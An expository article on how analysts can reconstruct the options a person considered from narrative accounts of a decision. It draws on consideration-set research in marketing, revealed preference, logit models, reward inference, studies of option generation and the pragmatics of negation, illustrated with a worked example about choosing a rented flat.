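# Reconstructing choice sets and unchosen alternatives from narrative text

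## What does it mean to have considered an option, and why does it matter for inferring preferences?

People who write about a decision in a review, forum post, interview or memoir usually name the option they chose and one or two they rejected. Reconstructing a choice set means working out from such a text which options the writer considered, including any the text doesn't mention. Inferring preferences from choices requires that list, because a choice is informative only relative to the rejected options. Marketing researchers have studied shoppers' short lists since the 1960s. Economists, linguists and psychologists have approached parts of the same problem in other ways. More recently, so have AI researchers who try to learn what people want from what they do and write.

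In an invented example, a writer explains that they recently moved to a flat on Mill Street, which is quiet and costs £900 a month, because the one by the station was noisy, though cheaper at £750. That same week, a letting agent was advertising a third flat, on Park Road, which was quiet and cost £800 a month. The writer doesn't mention that flat or the option of staying where they already lived.

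The *feasible set* contains every option the person could have taken, whether or not they knew of it. Here that means the three flats, the old home if the landlord would have renewed the lease, and any other flat the writer could afford. The *consideration set* contains the options the person weighed before choosing. The *mentioned set* contains the options, chosen and unchosen, that are named or described in the text, which here are Mill Street and the station flat. The *reconstructed set* is an analyst's estimate of the consideration set. An *unchosen alternative* is any option in the feasible set that the person did not take. This includes the station flat, which the writer rejected, and Park Road, which they may never have seen.

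| Option | Monthly rent | Noise | Feasible? | Mentioned? | Considered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill Street | £900 | quiet | yes | yes, as the choice | yes |
| By the station | £750 | noisy | yes | yes | yes, if the account is accurate |
| Park Road | £800 | quiet | yes | no | unknown |
| Staying put | not stated | not stated | if the lease allowed it | no | unknown |

An analyst who builds a reconstructed set is filling in the last column, including the two cells where the text offers nothing direct.

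Terminology varies. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2021) follows the usual practice in economics and calls the set a person actually chooses from the "choice set". *Consideration Set Influences on Consumer Decision-Making and Choice* (Shocker, Ben-Akiva and colleagues, 1991) reserves that term for the final version of the consideration set, immediately before the choice.

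### How much attention counts

When a writer is choosing a flat, saying that they "considered" one on Park Road can mean that they knew it existed, that it came to mind while they were deciding, that they compared it with another flat, or that they seriously weighed taking it. Suppose they scrolled past the listing on Monday, remembered on Wednesday that there was something on Park Road, and never opened the page. They knew of the flat and thought of it, but never compared it with anything. Whether it belongs in the choice set depends on which meaning of "considered" the analyst uses.

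Marketing scholars have defined consideration in several ways. Shocker and colleagues describe nested sets, the widest of which is everything anyone could buy. Within it is the awareness set, the options a given consumer knows of and thinks suitable for the purpose, and within that is the consideration set, the options that are salient or accessible on the particular occasion. An option can meet this definition fairly easily, and the set can change during a single decision. For example, a shop where the staff were once rude can come to mind and be dropped with hardly any thought. Hauser and Wernerfelt used a stricter definition, the brands a consumer "considers seriously", and noted that empirical studies had used quite a few different definitions.

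The difference between knowing about an option and considering it is large in practice. In *Advertising, consumer awareness, and choice*, Honka, Hortaçsu and Vitorino (2017) used survey data on Americans shopping for a bank account. On average, these shoppers were aware of 6.8 banks and considered 2.5, where considering a bank meant making the effort to investigate it. The two numbers were only weakly related across people, so an analyst cannot estimate how many banks someone considered by taking a fixed fraction of the number they knew about.

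Brown and Wildt (1992), in *Consideration set measurement*, tested how the definition of a consideration set affects its measurement. They gave 114 undergraduates two questionnaires about fast-food restaurants, soft drinks and petrol. Definitions tied to a specific situation produced smaller sets that better matched the purchases the students reported. Rewording a definition without changing its type made no substantial difference. This is mildly encouraging for work with text, since an account of one move concerns a specific situation, though filling in a questionnaire about soft drinks is quite different from describing where you live.

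For inferring preferences, it is useful to count an option as considered if the person gave it enough thought for passing it over to reflect their tastes. Shocker and colleagues credit Narayana and Markin with a distinction between "inert" brands, which the consumer knows of but has never seriously thought about, and "inept" brands, which the consumer would not buy because of, say, a bad experience or unfavourable information. A listing the writer never opened is inert, so their not choosing it is no evidence about its merits. If they dismissed a flat in ten seconds because the photographs showed damp, they still rejected it on its merits.

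In *Statistical properties of consideration sets*, Carson and Louviere (2014) model an option as staying out of the consideration set when its utility falls below a cutoff, which can happen because the person dislikes its attributes. Screening therefore partly reflects preferences, and an analyst who estimates tastes only from the options that survive it, without modelling the screening, gets biased answers. It seems to follow that a flat the writer ruled out on sight should count as weighed, if briefly, while a listing the writer never opened should not.

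Close attention to an option does not prove that the writer considered it, either. Shocker and colleagues describe a "comparison set" of products that affect a decision even though the buyer never considers buying them, as when an estate agent shows a client an expensive house to make the others look cheap. Likewise, the writer could have used the station flat's £750 rent to judge other rents in the area without ever meaning to live beside the trains.

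### What a choice reveals

Economists use the principle of revealed preference to infer people's preferences from their choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences gives the simplest form of the principle, which is that X is at least as good as Y for a person if they choose X from some set that also contains Y. The inference therefore depends on what the set contained. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, point out that the standard argument implicitly assumes that the person considered every feasible alternative. Their example is someone who looks only at the first page of search results and chooses the best item there. If they would have liked an item on page two more, an observer who concludes that they preferred the first-page item is mistaken.

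In the example of the flats, if the writer never noticed Park Road, they chose Mill Street over a flat that cost £150 a month less. Noise is the only other difference on record, so in that case quiet appears to be worth at least £150 a month to them.

Now suppose that the writer noticed Park Road, weighed it and turned it down. It was as quiet as Mill Street and £100 cheaper, so neither rent nor noise can explain the choice. Unless the writer made a mistake, Mill Street had some other advantage or Park Road had some other drawback, and the difference was worth at least £100 a month to them. The earlier conclusion about quiet may also no longer hold. If they chose Mill Street over Park Road for its large kitchen, the extra £150 over the station flat paid for the quiet and the kitchen together, and nobody can tell how much was for each. If they rejected Park Road because it was damp, £150 is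 still a lower bound on the value of quiet. The sentence the writer posted is the same in all these cases.

Staying put raises a similar difficulty. Formal models of shopping usually include an option to buy nothing, and *Consider or Choose?* (Akchen and Mitrofanov, 2023) follows the standard assumption that this option is always available. But a tenant may not be able to stay in their current home. If the writer could have stayed and considered doing so, their move shows that they preferred Mill Street to their old home. If they had to leave because the landlord was selling, the move doesn't show whether they wanted to leave at all.

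Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, describes two extremes. If a person considered every feasible option, their choice shows which one they rank highest. If they had access to, or considered, only the option they took, their choice reveals nothing about their preferences. Most real decisions fall somewhere in between, and the observer doesn't know where. Masatlioglu and colleagues note that without some restriction on what a person might have overlooked, any pattern of choices is compatible with any preferences, because one can always claim that the person ignored every option they didn't choose.

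Saying that the writer preferred Park Road but took Mill Street treats a preference as a state of mind that a choice can fail to express. The Stanford entry calls this the mentalist reading and contrasts it with the behaviourist one, common among economists, on which preferences only summarise patterns of choice. A strict behaviourist has little use for asking what the writer noticed, so reconstructing consideration sets makes sense mainly to people who lean towards the mentalist reading.

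The choice set can also change what an option means to the chooser. In an example from the same entry, a polite dinner guest declines the last apple in the bowl but would have taken it if the bowl had also held an orange. Her taste for apples is the same in both cases, but an analyst who did not know about the orange would misread it.

### Putting the set into a formula

People are not perfectly consistent, and analysts never see everything that matters to them, so applied work usually replaces the strict rule with probabilities. The commonest version is the *logit model*, in which an option's probability is proportional to the exponential of its utility. If V(i) is the utility of option i and C is the consideration set, then

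P(i | C) = exp(V(i)) / Σ exp(V(j)), where the sum runs over every option j in C.

The unchosen options enter through the sum underneath. For illustration, let each £100 of rent cost the writer one unit of utility and let quiet add two. Mill Street then scores −9 + 2 = −7, the station flat −7.5 and Park Road −6. The probability of choosing Mill Street is

- without Park Road: exp(−7) / [exp(−7) + exp(−7.5)] ≈ 0.62
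- with Park Road: exp(−7) / [exp(−7) + exp(−7.5) + exp(−6)] ≈ 0.23

The writer's tastes are the same in both lines. The choice went from more likely than not to mildly surprising only because the choice set changed.

To estimate utilities, the analyst starts from the choice and looks for the values that would make it probable under the formula. If the sum includes Park Road, the obvious way to make the choice of Mill Street more probable is to conclude that rent matters less to this writer than it really does. The size of this error depends on the rest of the data.

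The formula gives odds of about 1.65 to 1 for Mill Street against the station flat in both lines, because adding a third option takes probability from the first two in proportion to their probabilities. In real choices, however, a new option often draws mostly from the options it resembles. Shocker and colleagues suspected that researchers' arbitrary lists of alternatives were part of the reason.

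### Two ways to get the set wrong

*False inclusion* means adding to the reconstructed set an option the person never considered, and *false exclusion* means leaving out one they did. If the writer never saw Park Road, an analyst who adds it makes a false inclusion. If the writer viewed it, smelled the damp and left, an analyst who works only from the two flats in the text makes a false exclusion.

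A well-known example of false inclusion comes from AI research on reward inference, which tries to work out from a person's behaviour what a machine should pursue on their behalf. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because it is the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw a cheaper, larger packet concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The error comes from the robot's assumption about what the shopper saw, not from the logit formula it uses, which includes a multiplier for how reliably people pick the better option.

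Both errors come from easy shortcuts. One is to assume that the person considered everything on the market, which invites false inclusion. According to Barseghyan and colleagues, the most common approach in economics is to assume, often without saying so, that people chose from the whole feasible set or some known part of it. The other shortcut is to count only the options the person reports, which produces false exclusion. Carson and Louviere describe a buyer who, when a survey later asks what they considered, lists only the options they were most likely to have chosen. Treating the mentioned set as the consideration set carries the same risk.

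Freedman and colleagues sort mistaken choice sets by whether they are too small, too large, or partly overlapping with the true set. A partly overlapping set contains both kinds of error. They note that a mistake is easy to detect when the person picks something the analyst had thought impossible. This can't happen with narrative text, because the analyst starts from the option the writer says they took and builds the set around it.

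In a comparison task, a researcher shows someone two items and asks which is better, so the researcher knows what the options were. Freedman and colleagues contrast this with demonstrations, where an observer sees what a person did and has to assume what else they could have done. A story about a past decision is closer to a demonstration.

Barseghyan and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a choice set may be missing from the data. It may exist but not have been recorded, as when a study of college enrolment lacks the list of colleges that admitted each student. Or it may exist only in a person's head, like the computers a shopper happened to know about. A forum post about a flat usually has both problems, since the analyst lacks the week's listings and does not know which of them the writer read.

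A recorded menu solves only the first problem, because people overlook available options. Comparing choices across menus can still reveal some of what a person considered. Masatlioglu and colleagues show that if removing an unchosen option changes what a person picks, the person must have been paying attention to that option, provided that removing an option they ignore doesn't change which others they consider. This test requires watching the same person choose from different menus, and the writer moved only once. But the post includes a stated reason, which a log of choices rarely does. "Cheaper but noisy" is evidence that the writer compared the station flat with Mill Street on price and noise.

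## How do people arrive at the few options they weigh?

The writer took Mill Street, so they certainly considered it. Emenuga (2023), in *Filtering Down to Size*, notes that nobody can infer whether a person considered an unchosen option without assuming something about how people form consideration sets. Theories of consideration supply those assumptions, which give an analyst a prior estimate of what the writer probably considered, independent of what the post mentions.

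The idea comes from marketing. In 1969 John Howard and Jagdish Sheth introduced the "evoked set", the brands a buyer considers when contemplating a purchase in a product class (quoted by Shocker and colleagues). In the early 1970s a test market for a new product often cost one to two million dollars, so market researchers turned to simulated stores and choice models. According to *Non-Compensatory (and Compensatory) Models of Consideration-Set Decisions* (Hauser, Ding and Gaskin, 2009), they quickly discovered that accurate sales forecasts depended on modelling which brands each shopper considered.

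Hauser's 1978 analysis suggests that the set of brands a person considers explains more about their choice than their preferences within that set. The set accounted for 78% of the uncertainty that his model could explain, and measured preferences among those brands accounted for the other 22%. Part of the 78% comes from having fewer options. Narrowing 32 equally likely deodorants to four, for example, removes three of the five bits of uncertainty about which one a shopper will buy. Part of it also reflects preference, since people leave out brands they dislike.

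Akchen and Mitrofanov tested an extreme version of the idea, in which shoppers form a consideration set and then pick from it at random. On real grocery data, this model predicted purchases about as well as models with far more elaborate rules for the final choice.

### The cost of one more option

In 1961 the economist George Stigler argued that each further search tends to benefit a shopper less than the last but takes just as much effort, so at some point the shopper should stop. But a shopper who has finished searching knows which brand is best and should keep buying it, which leaves a consideration set of one. In *An Evaluation Cost Model of Consideration Sets*, Hauser and Wernerfelt (1990) argue that people keep several brands in the set because the best one varies from one occasion to the next. Someone might keep retsina, a resinous Greek wine, for dinners with Greek guests and hardly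 ever want it otherwise.

Their model contains two costs. Evaluating an unfamiliar brand takes effort once, as when someone tastes a wine or asks an expert about it. After that, including the brand in a decision takes a little thought every time. If u(1), …, u(n) are the utilities of the n considered brands on a given occasion, and d(j) is the cost of thinking about brand j, the set is worth

E[max(u(1), …, u(n))] − Σ d(j),

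where E means the expected value. The shopper adds a brand they have already evaluated if

E[max(u(1), …, u(n+1))] − E[max(u(1), …, u(n))] > d(n+1),

and drops one whose contribution falls below its cost. Before evaluating a new brand at all, they must expect it to repay the thinking cost plus a share of the one-off cost, spread over future purchases.

Hauser and Wernerfelt assumed normally distributed utilities, but the logit model gives a simpler formula. When n options look equally good beforehand, the expected utility of the best one rises with ln(n), so one more option adds ln((n+1)/n). A sixth option therefore adds ln(6/5), or about 0.18. In the example of the flats, one unit of utility is worth £100 a month, which gives these figures for flats that look equally good on paper:

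| Flat added | Gain in utility | Worth per month | Worth over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.69 | £69 | £832 |
| Third | 0.41 | £41 | £487 |
| Fourth | 0.29 | £29 | £345 |
| Fifth | 0.22 | £22 | £268 |
| Sixth | 0.18 | £18 | £219 |

If the writer expects to stay a year, they should view five flats if each viewing costs them £250 in time and trouble, or twelve if it costs £100. The post doesn't include the cost of a viewing or the expected length of stay.

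The model also implies that options people evaluate early have an advantage, because they have to meet a lower standard. Hauser and Wernerfelt compared this prediction with an analysis of 129 brands, in which the second brand to enter a market got about 71% of the pioneer's share and the sixth about 41%. Their model gives almost identical numbers, but they had chosen its weights to fit these data, which they concede weakens the evidence.

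Hauser and Wernerfelt claim that shoppers' judgments produce roughly the same results, on average, as computing expected maximums would, not that shoppers do the computation. They tested the model on aggregate data. According to Shocker and colleagues, John Roberts and James Lattin found support for a similar model at the level of individuals. Shocker and colleagues doubt, however, that people screen every product in a class, as the model implies.

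### How many options people consider

Hauser and Wernerfelt gathered average set sizes from published studies and from a commercial database of market tests. In the database, the average set was 2.2 brands for air fresheners, 3.3 for frozen dinners, 3.9 for deodorants, 4.0 for coffee, 6.1 for shampoo and 6.9 for beer. The number of brands available ranged from 6 to 47. For cars, Hauser and colleagues put the typical American buyer's set at five or six out of more than 350.

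People vary a lot around these averages. In a survey of 299 people about deodorants, 32% considered one or two, another 32% considered three, 23% considered four and 13% considered more. In a different study, nearly a third of people considered at least seven laundry detergents. An analyst who assumes that every writer weighed four options will often be wrong.

The counts also depend on the method. Some published figures are for brands people bought over a year or two rather than brands they considered. *Measuring consideration sets through recall or recognition* (2004) compared two common measures across 670 households. Asking people to recognise brands produced larger sets than asking them to recall brands, although some strong brands appeared more often in the recalled sets. The households also appeared more sensitive to price and less loyal to brands under the recognition measure.

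All these studies count brands within one product category. Shocker and colleagues object that people form consideration sets for a purpose, so someone buying a present may weigh a camera against a watch or a pen. Likewise, someone tired of their flat might weigh moving against soundproofing the bedroom, and counting only flats would leave out the soundproofing.

### What comes to mind

Someone deciding where to have lunch usually has to remember the options, unlike a shopper who can see them on a shelf. *Recall and Consumer Consideration Sets* (Nedungadi, 1990) reports two experiments on whether memory alone could change a choice. The experiments used prompts to make some brands easier to recall than others, in product categories whose structure was already known. The prompts changed which brands people considered and chose, but not how they evaluated them. Nedungadi concluded that for someone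 to choose a brand from memory, they must recall it and fail to recall any brand they would have preferred.

The logit formula shows how large such an effect could be. With the tastes assumed earlier, the writer would choose Park Road with probability 0.63 if it came to mind alongside the other two flats. If there is a 50% chance that it comes to mind, the probability of choosing it is 0.31. If a friend mentions the flat and raises that chance to 90%, the probability of choosing it rises to 0.57, even though the writer cares about rent and quiet as much as before.

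A person's purpose also affects which options come to mind. In research that Shocker and colleagues review, people thought of different products when given different uses, and they largely agreed on what they would consider for a given use. An analyst can use this when a post explains why the writer wanted to move. A writer who had started working nights, for instance, would think of quiet flats more readily than flats near bars.

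It is less clear whether people store consideration sets in memory or build a new one each time, a question Nedungadi also raised. If they build a new one each time, what someone usually considers is weak evidence of what they considered in a particular week.

### Screening rules

Hauser (2014) argues in *Consideration-set heuristics* that when there are many options, or many attributes to compare, it is rational to shorten the list with a simple rule first. Akchen and Mitrofanov give the example of a traveller who finds 500 hotels on a booking site. The traveller filters for three stars, a guest rating of at least 7 and a price between $150 and $200 a night, and three hotels remain. These filters would also exclude a hotel rated 9 at $145, though the traveller might have liked it best.

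Hauser and colleagues describe several screening rules, which for flats would look like this:

- **Conjunctive:** a flat must meet a minimum on every attribute, such as costing under £950, being quiet and lying within half an hour of work.
- **Disjunctive:** one sufficiently good attribute is enough, so the writer considers any flat next to the office and any flat under £600.
- **Lexicographic:** the writer ranks flats on the most important attribute, uses the next one to break ties, and stops at some cutoff.
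- **Elimination by aspects:** the writer picks one feature, discards every flat that lacks it, and repeats this with another feature.

Under a conjunctive rule or elimination by aspects, nothing can make up for failing a requirement. If the writer began by eliminating noisy flats, they rejected the station flat at £750 and would have rejected it even at £400. The phrase "cheaper but noisy" fits that explanation and one in which the writer weighed the saving against the noise equally well.

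In a study at MIT, people sorted 100 vehicle descriptions into those they would consider, wouldn't consider or were unsure about. They sorted the first 50 in silence and the rest while talking, and then explained their rules. Most (87%) took less than eight seconds per vehicle. Independent judges concluded that 76% had used a cognitively simple rule, though that conclusion depends partly on how well people can describe what they just did. Laroche, Kim and Matsui (2003), in *Which decision heuristics are used in consideration set formation?*, inferred the rules from people's selections of beers and fast-food outlets, and found the conjunctive rule was the most common.

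Screening can exclude options that would have done well in a full comparison. In 2008 Buick tied with Lexus for first place in a major dependability survey, yet about half of American consumers rejected cars made by General Motors, Buick's parent company, without evaluating them. Their choices therefore reveal little about how much they valued reliability.

Hauser and colleagues expect people to use simple rules mainly when they face many options, many features or time pressure, and early in a decision. With few options, or after an initial screening, people are more likely to trade one feature against another.

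### Decisions without a menu

Many of the decisions people write about come with no list of options. Somebody whose car breaks down on the way to the airport has to think of things to do before choosing among them. Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Options and Choosing Between Them Depend on Distinct Forms of Value*, studied this step in nine experiments with 3,972 people in the United States. They found that to come up with options, people rely on stored estimates of how valuable those options have been in the past, which takes much less effort than working out the consequences of every possibility. Other experiments suggest that people also tend to think of options that are likely or easy to recall.

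Language models have made it possible to study problems with no fixed set of answers. Srinivasan, Acierno and Phillips (2022), in *The shape of option generation in open-ended decision problems*, gave 477 people common and uncommon problems, such as a friend who has forgotten his concert ticket or a partner who needs a drug the couple can't afford. Each person listed six or eight things they could do. A language model converted every answer into a list of numbers, so that the distance between two lists measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

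Srinivasan and colleagues required participants to give a fixed number of answers to each problem. Different people's first answers to the same problem were similar, but their later answers varied more, and participants rated their own later answers as worse. Across problems, each person's first answers had little in common, while their later ones converged on all-purpose responses such as doing nothing. An analyst can therefore guess a writer's first idea more reliably than their fifth. But participants may have given some of the later answers only to reach the required number, and would not have considered them in real life.

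Dracheva and Phillips (2025), in *Naturalistic action sampling as foraging in the option space*, asked 134 people to list options and recorded how long each one took to come to mind. They let people stop whenever they liked within three minutes and paid extra for options beyond the seventh. Successive options were mostly close in meaning, with occasional jumps to something quite different, and larger jumps tended to take slightly longer. This pattern resembles how people search memory when they list animals, although the data did not clearly favour the exact mathematical form the researchers had predicted. So if a stranded driver writes that they rang a taxi firm, it is reasonable to guess that they also thought of asking someone for a lift.

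*Risk preferences in option generation* found that people more inclined to take risks came up with more risky options, so the options that come to mind might themselves be evidence of a person's values. *Different Trajectories through Option Space in Humans and LLMs* found that a language model's sequence of options followed a different path from people's, despite some overall similarities. Asking a language model what someone in the writer's position would have thought of may therefore give a plausible list in the wrong order.

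### Expectations about the unmentioned options

| Account | Probably weighed | Probably not weighed |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation cost | promising options that were easy to check, especially early ones | options that took effort to investigate, or turned up after several good ones |
| Memory | familiar options, and ones that something had recently brought to mind | good options that nothing prompted the person to recall |
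| Screening | options that met a few requirements | options that failed one requirement, however good otherwise |
| Option generation | common options that had worked before, and ones similar to those named | unusual options |

The writer already knew the old flat, so staying put would have taken little effort to evaluate. If that effort helps determine which options people weigh, the writer probably weighed staying, provided the lease allowed it. The experiments on option generation make this less certain, because all-purpose answers like doing nothing tended to come late.

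Whether the writer considered Park Road depends more on facts outside the post. Its listing would have taken a minute to read, and it would have met any limit on noise or rent that Mill Street met. It could still have failed some other requirement, such as the number of bedrooms, or the writer may never have looked at its agent's website.

Set sizes give a starting estimate of how likely the writer was to have weighed a particular flat. Suppose 30 flats met the writer's basic needs that week and the writer weighed four, as a typical deodorant buyer might. The post mentions two, so the writer weighed two of the other 28, and a flat picked at random from those 28 had a 7% chance of being one of the two. Park Road was cheaper than Mill Street and just as quiet, so an analyst might raise the estimate for Park Road to 30%.

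The choice of Mill Street then brings the probability that Park Road was in the set back down, from 30% to about 14% by Bayes' rule. This is because, under the tastes assumed earlier, the writer was less likely to choose Mill Street with Park Road in the set (0.23) than without it (0.62). But the calculation assumes that the writer's tastes are known, and those tastes are what the analyst wanted to find out.

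## What does it show when a writer names an option they did not take?

Suppose the writer's post had also mentioned Park Road. Based on typical set sizes and the choice of Mill Street, the probability that the writer considered Park Road was about 14% before accounting for the mention. How much the mention should raise that probability depends on the *mention rate*, which is the probability that a writer names an option they considered, and on the probability that they name an option they did not consider.

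Suppose 20% of people who had weighed the flat on Park Road would write "I could have had the one on Park Road", and 5% of people who only heard of it after moving would write the same. The sentence then raises the probability that the writer had weighed the flat from 14% to 39%. Hardly anyone would write "We viewed Park Road and turned it down" about a flat they never weighed. If 0.5% of them would, compared with 20% of people who had weighed it, that sentence raises the probability from 14% to 87%.

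Unchosen options enter a text in at least six ways. The strengths in this table are rough judgements, not measured frequencies.

| Form | Evidence of consideration | The writer weighed it | The writer may not have weighed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection | strong | "We viewed the station flat and said no." | "I refused to live on a main road," from someone who never looked at a flat on one |
| Comparison | fairly strong, if the option was available | "The station flat was cheaper but noisy." | "Mill Street is quieter than my sister's place." |
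| Denial | moderate | "We didn't take the station flat in the end." | "We didn't buy," from someone whose parents expected them to |
| Counterfactual | weak | "I could have had Park Road. The agent was holding it for me." | "I could have had Park Road for £800," from someone who saw the listing after moving |
| Regret | weak | "I wish I'd stuck with my first choice, Park Road." | "I wish I'd known about Park Road." |
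| Advice | weak | "Try Park Road, which I nearly took." | "Try Park Road before you sign anything." |

The examples of counterfactuals, regret and advice in the third column each include a detail from before the choice. Only that detail makes them convincing evidence that the writer knew about the option at the time. Without it, the writer could have discovered the option after choosing.

### Rejections and comparisons

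A rejection usually describes something the writer did at the time, such as viewing a flat or arguing about it with a partner, but it can also state a rule. For example, "I refused to live on a main road" states a requirement that the writer may have applied to ten listings or to none.

It also matters who rejected the option. "The station flat didn't work out" could mean that the landlord picked another tenant. In that case the writer considered the flat and may have preferred it to Mill Street. An analyst who records that the writer rejected it would correctly include it in the consideration set but could get the writer's preference backwards.

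A comparison may also involve something the writer could not have chosen. People compare a new flat with their old one, with a friend's, or with whatever they think is normal for the area, and the grammar is the same whether or not the other flat was available to rent. Software can pick out comparative sentences, but someone still has to check that the writer could have taken either option.

### Why people bother to deny something

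Naming an option that was not taken usually suggests that it was a plausible choice. "We didn't take the station flat" and "we didn't take the lighthouse" can both be true, but nobody would write the second without a reason. In 1965 the psychologist Peter Wason argued that people find a denial natural when it contradicts something plausible. "A whale is not a fish" sounds more natural than "a whale is not a motorcycle" because people do mistake whales for fish.

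Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008), in *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle*, tested this by recording brain activity. They first had 30 students rate sentences for truth and for naturalness in conversation. Students found some denials both true and natural, such as "with proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very dangerous". Others, such as the statement that bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous, seemed just as true but odd. Naturalness averaged 3.9 on a five-point scale for the first kind and 1.9 for the second.

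Another 24 students then read such sentences one word at a time. The researchers measured the N400, a brain response that is larger when a word is harder to fit into the meaning of a sentence. In natural denials, false words produced a larger N400 than true ones, as in positive statements. In unnatural denials, true words produced an N400 about as large as false ones did. Readers apparently expect a denial to have a point, and they immediately have trouble with one that is true but pointless.

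Researchers disagree about what makes a denial worth stating. It may be that somebody expected the opposite, or that the denial tells the listener something useful. Nordmeyer and Frank (2014), in *A pragmatic account of the processing of negative sentences*, showed people three or four characters and varied how many of them had, for example, apples. People then saw a new character and judged whether a sentence such as "Bob has no apples" was true. The more of the earlier characters had apples, the faster people tended to confirm a true denial, although they slowed slightly when all the earlier characters had them.

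Nordmeyer and Frank explained the pattern with a model of a speaker who prefers short, informative phrases. If a phrase fits k of the people in view and costs c to say, then

P(phrase) ∝ exp(−c) / k.

When the three other characters all have apples, "no apples" fits only Bob, so k = 1. When nobody has any, it fits all four and gets a quarter of the weight. The model's predictions correlated with response times at 0.76, and at 0.90 once the researchers added a term for how surprising it was to see an empty-handed character at all. That term accounts for the slight slowing.

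In a follow-up, *The pragmatics of negation across contexts* (Nordmeyer and Frank, 2015), 184 adults rated sentences such as "Abby doesn't have an apple" on a seven-point scale. Abby always had something else, such as a cat. Ratings were about 0.7 points higher when the other characters had apples than when they had nothing. Ratings did not differ between when the others had nothing and when they all had cats too. This counts against an older idea that a denial sounds natural because it picks out the odd one out, since Abby with her cat stood out among characters who had nothing but not among cat owners.

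It doesn't settle the larger dispute, because seeing three characters with apples also leads people to expect a fourth. In *On the pragmatic licensing of negation*, Xiang uses four more experiments to argue that informativeness is the better explanation. On this view, an expectation makes a denial easier to understand only if it raises the question that the denial answers.

In both accounts, the expectation or question can belong to the reader, so naming an option doesn't prove that the writer considered it. A writer whose parents kept asking about mortgages may write "we didn't buy" without ever having thought of buying. Earlier messages in the same thread may show who brought the option up.

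There is still some reason to take a denial seriously. In another experiment from the 2015 paper, people rated denials as less natural when Abby had a cat than when she had nothing. Nordmeyer and Frank suggest that this is because "Abby has a cat" would have given more information. Similarly, in the post, "we took Mill Street" gives more information than "we didn't take the station flat". A writer who adds the denial anyway probably has another reason, and having nearly taken the station flat would be a good one.

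### What a denied option suggests about the others

A denial also hints at options it doesn't name. If someone says "this is not a dog", listeners think of wolves before they think of screwdrivers. Kruszewski, Paperno and colleagues (2017) measured this in *There Is No Logical Negation Here, But There Are Alternatives*. They matched 50 nouns with possible alternatives to make 2,649 pairs, and put each pair into two sentences. In the first, for example, something was not a dog but a wolf; in the second, no dog was present but a wolf was. At least ten people rated how plausible each sentence was, from 1 to 5.

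The researchers then tried to predict the ratings from word use alone. They represented each noun as a list of numbers summarising which words appeared near it in 2.8 billion words of text, and measured how similar the lists were. On pairs set aside for testing, similarity correlated with the average ratings at 0.86 for the first sentence and 0.89 for the second. The researchers' own ratings of the same pairs correlated with the participants' at 0.89 and 0.93, so there was little room for improvement.

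Those correlations may be somewhat inflated, because it is harder to rank middling options than to tell wolves from screwdrivers. Kruszewski and colleagues dropped every pair on which raters disagreed too much, more than half of the total, and they acknowledge that this probably removed many middling cases.

Capuano, Dudschig and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic Similarity of Alternatives Fostered by Conversational Negation*, asked people to fill in a blank with an alternative. Their answers after a denial were again similar to the denied noun, and more so than answers after a matching positive sentence, such as "There is a dog here, and there is a ___ there". So the effect isn't only a habit of mentioning similar things together. But it depended on the wording, appearing in three of the four sentence frames.

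Kruszewski and colleagues note that this is useful for extracting facts from text. "Picasso did not own a chihuahua" is some evidence that he owned another kind of dog. Similarly, "we didn't get the Honda" suggests that the writer bought a different car, probably a similar one. Concluding that they also considered a Toyota requires a further inference. In these studies, raters judged what would make sense to say, and nobody was choosing between options.

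Word similarity can also mislead. The measure gave high scores to pairs like "lizard" and "tongue", which belong to the same topic but can't replace each other. It would probably miss alternatives that serve the same purpose but have little else in common, such as moving house and soundproofing the bedroom.

The wording of a denial often doesn't show which part of it the writer is contrasting. In an example that Kruszewski and colleagues take from earlier research, "Johnny didn't travel to Manchester by train" can suggest another traveller, another city or another means of transport, depending on which word is stressed. "We didn't rent by the station" is similarly ambiguous in print, where readers can't hear the stress. The writer might have rented elsewhere or bought by the station, and those readings imply quite different consideration sets.

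### Unusual options

Some rejected options reveal more about the writer's tastes than about the particular choice. *Inverse option generation* gives the example of a friend planning dinner for a vegetarian couple, who says, "maybe pizza, burritos, or penne alfredo? No, let's make a stir-fry." Pizza comes to mind easily because it is common. Penne alfredo is less common, but people also tend to think of options they value, so a listener may conclude that the friend especially likes it. Across four studies, people made such inferences, apparently by reasoning backwards from their own sense of how options come to mind.

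Bayes' rule shows why the unusual option is stronger evidence of what the friend loves. Suppose one person in ten loves any given dish. Pizza comes to mind for 90% of the people who love it and 60% of everyone else, while penne alfredo comes to mind for 50% of those who love it and 2% of everyone else. Hearing "pizza" raises the probability that the friend loves that dish from 10% to 14%, while hearing "penne alfredo" raises the probability for that dish to 74%.

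Choosing the stir-fry shows what the friend preferred for that dinner, but the fact that they thought of penne alfredo suggests they like it in general. An analyst who looked only at the choice would see only evidence against the pasta.

The four studies show that people draw this conclusion, but it may still be wrong. Options also come to mind because they are striking. *Why Did That Come to Mind*, in Nautilus, describes research in which people asked to think of zoo animals were more likely to think of large, dangerous and visually striking ones than of furry, quiet ones. If the writer of the post had joked about renting a houseboat, they might secretly want to live on the water, or they might have thought of a houseboat only because houseboats are memorable.

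The evidence is also weaker in an edited post than in speech. The friend in the example is thinking aloud, so the list is more or less what came to mind. Someone writing a week later can choose which ideas to include.

### "I could have" and "if only"

A counterfactual describes something that could have happened but didn't. People often produce one after a bad outcome by looking for a change that would have prevented it. That change may not have been an option anyone considered.

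Xie and Beck (2022), in *The Bidirectional Relation Between Counterfactual Thinking and Closeness, Controllability, and Exceptionality*, review evidence that people are more likely to imagine a different outcome when the real one was a near miss, when someone could have controlled the cause, or when something unusual happened. In one study they describe, participants read about a man who got home late and found that his wife had just died of a heart attack. He was late partly because he had stopped for a drink and partly because a flock of sheep had blocked the road. Participants mostly imagined him skipping the drink. Nothing suggests that he had weighed the drink against being there to save her, but her death made going straight home look like an option he had passed up.

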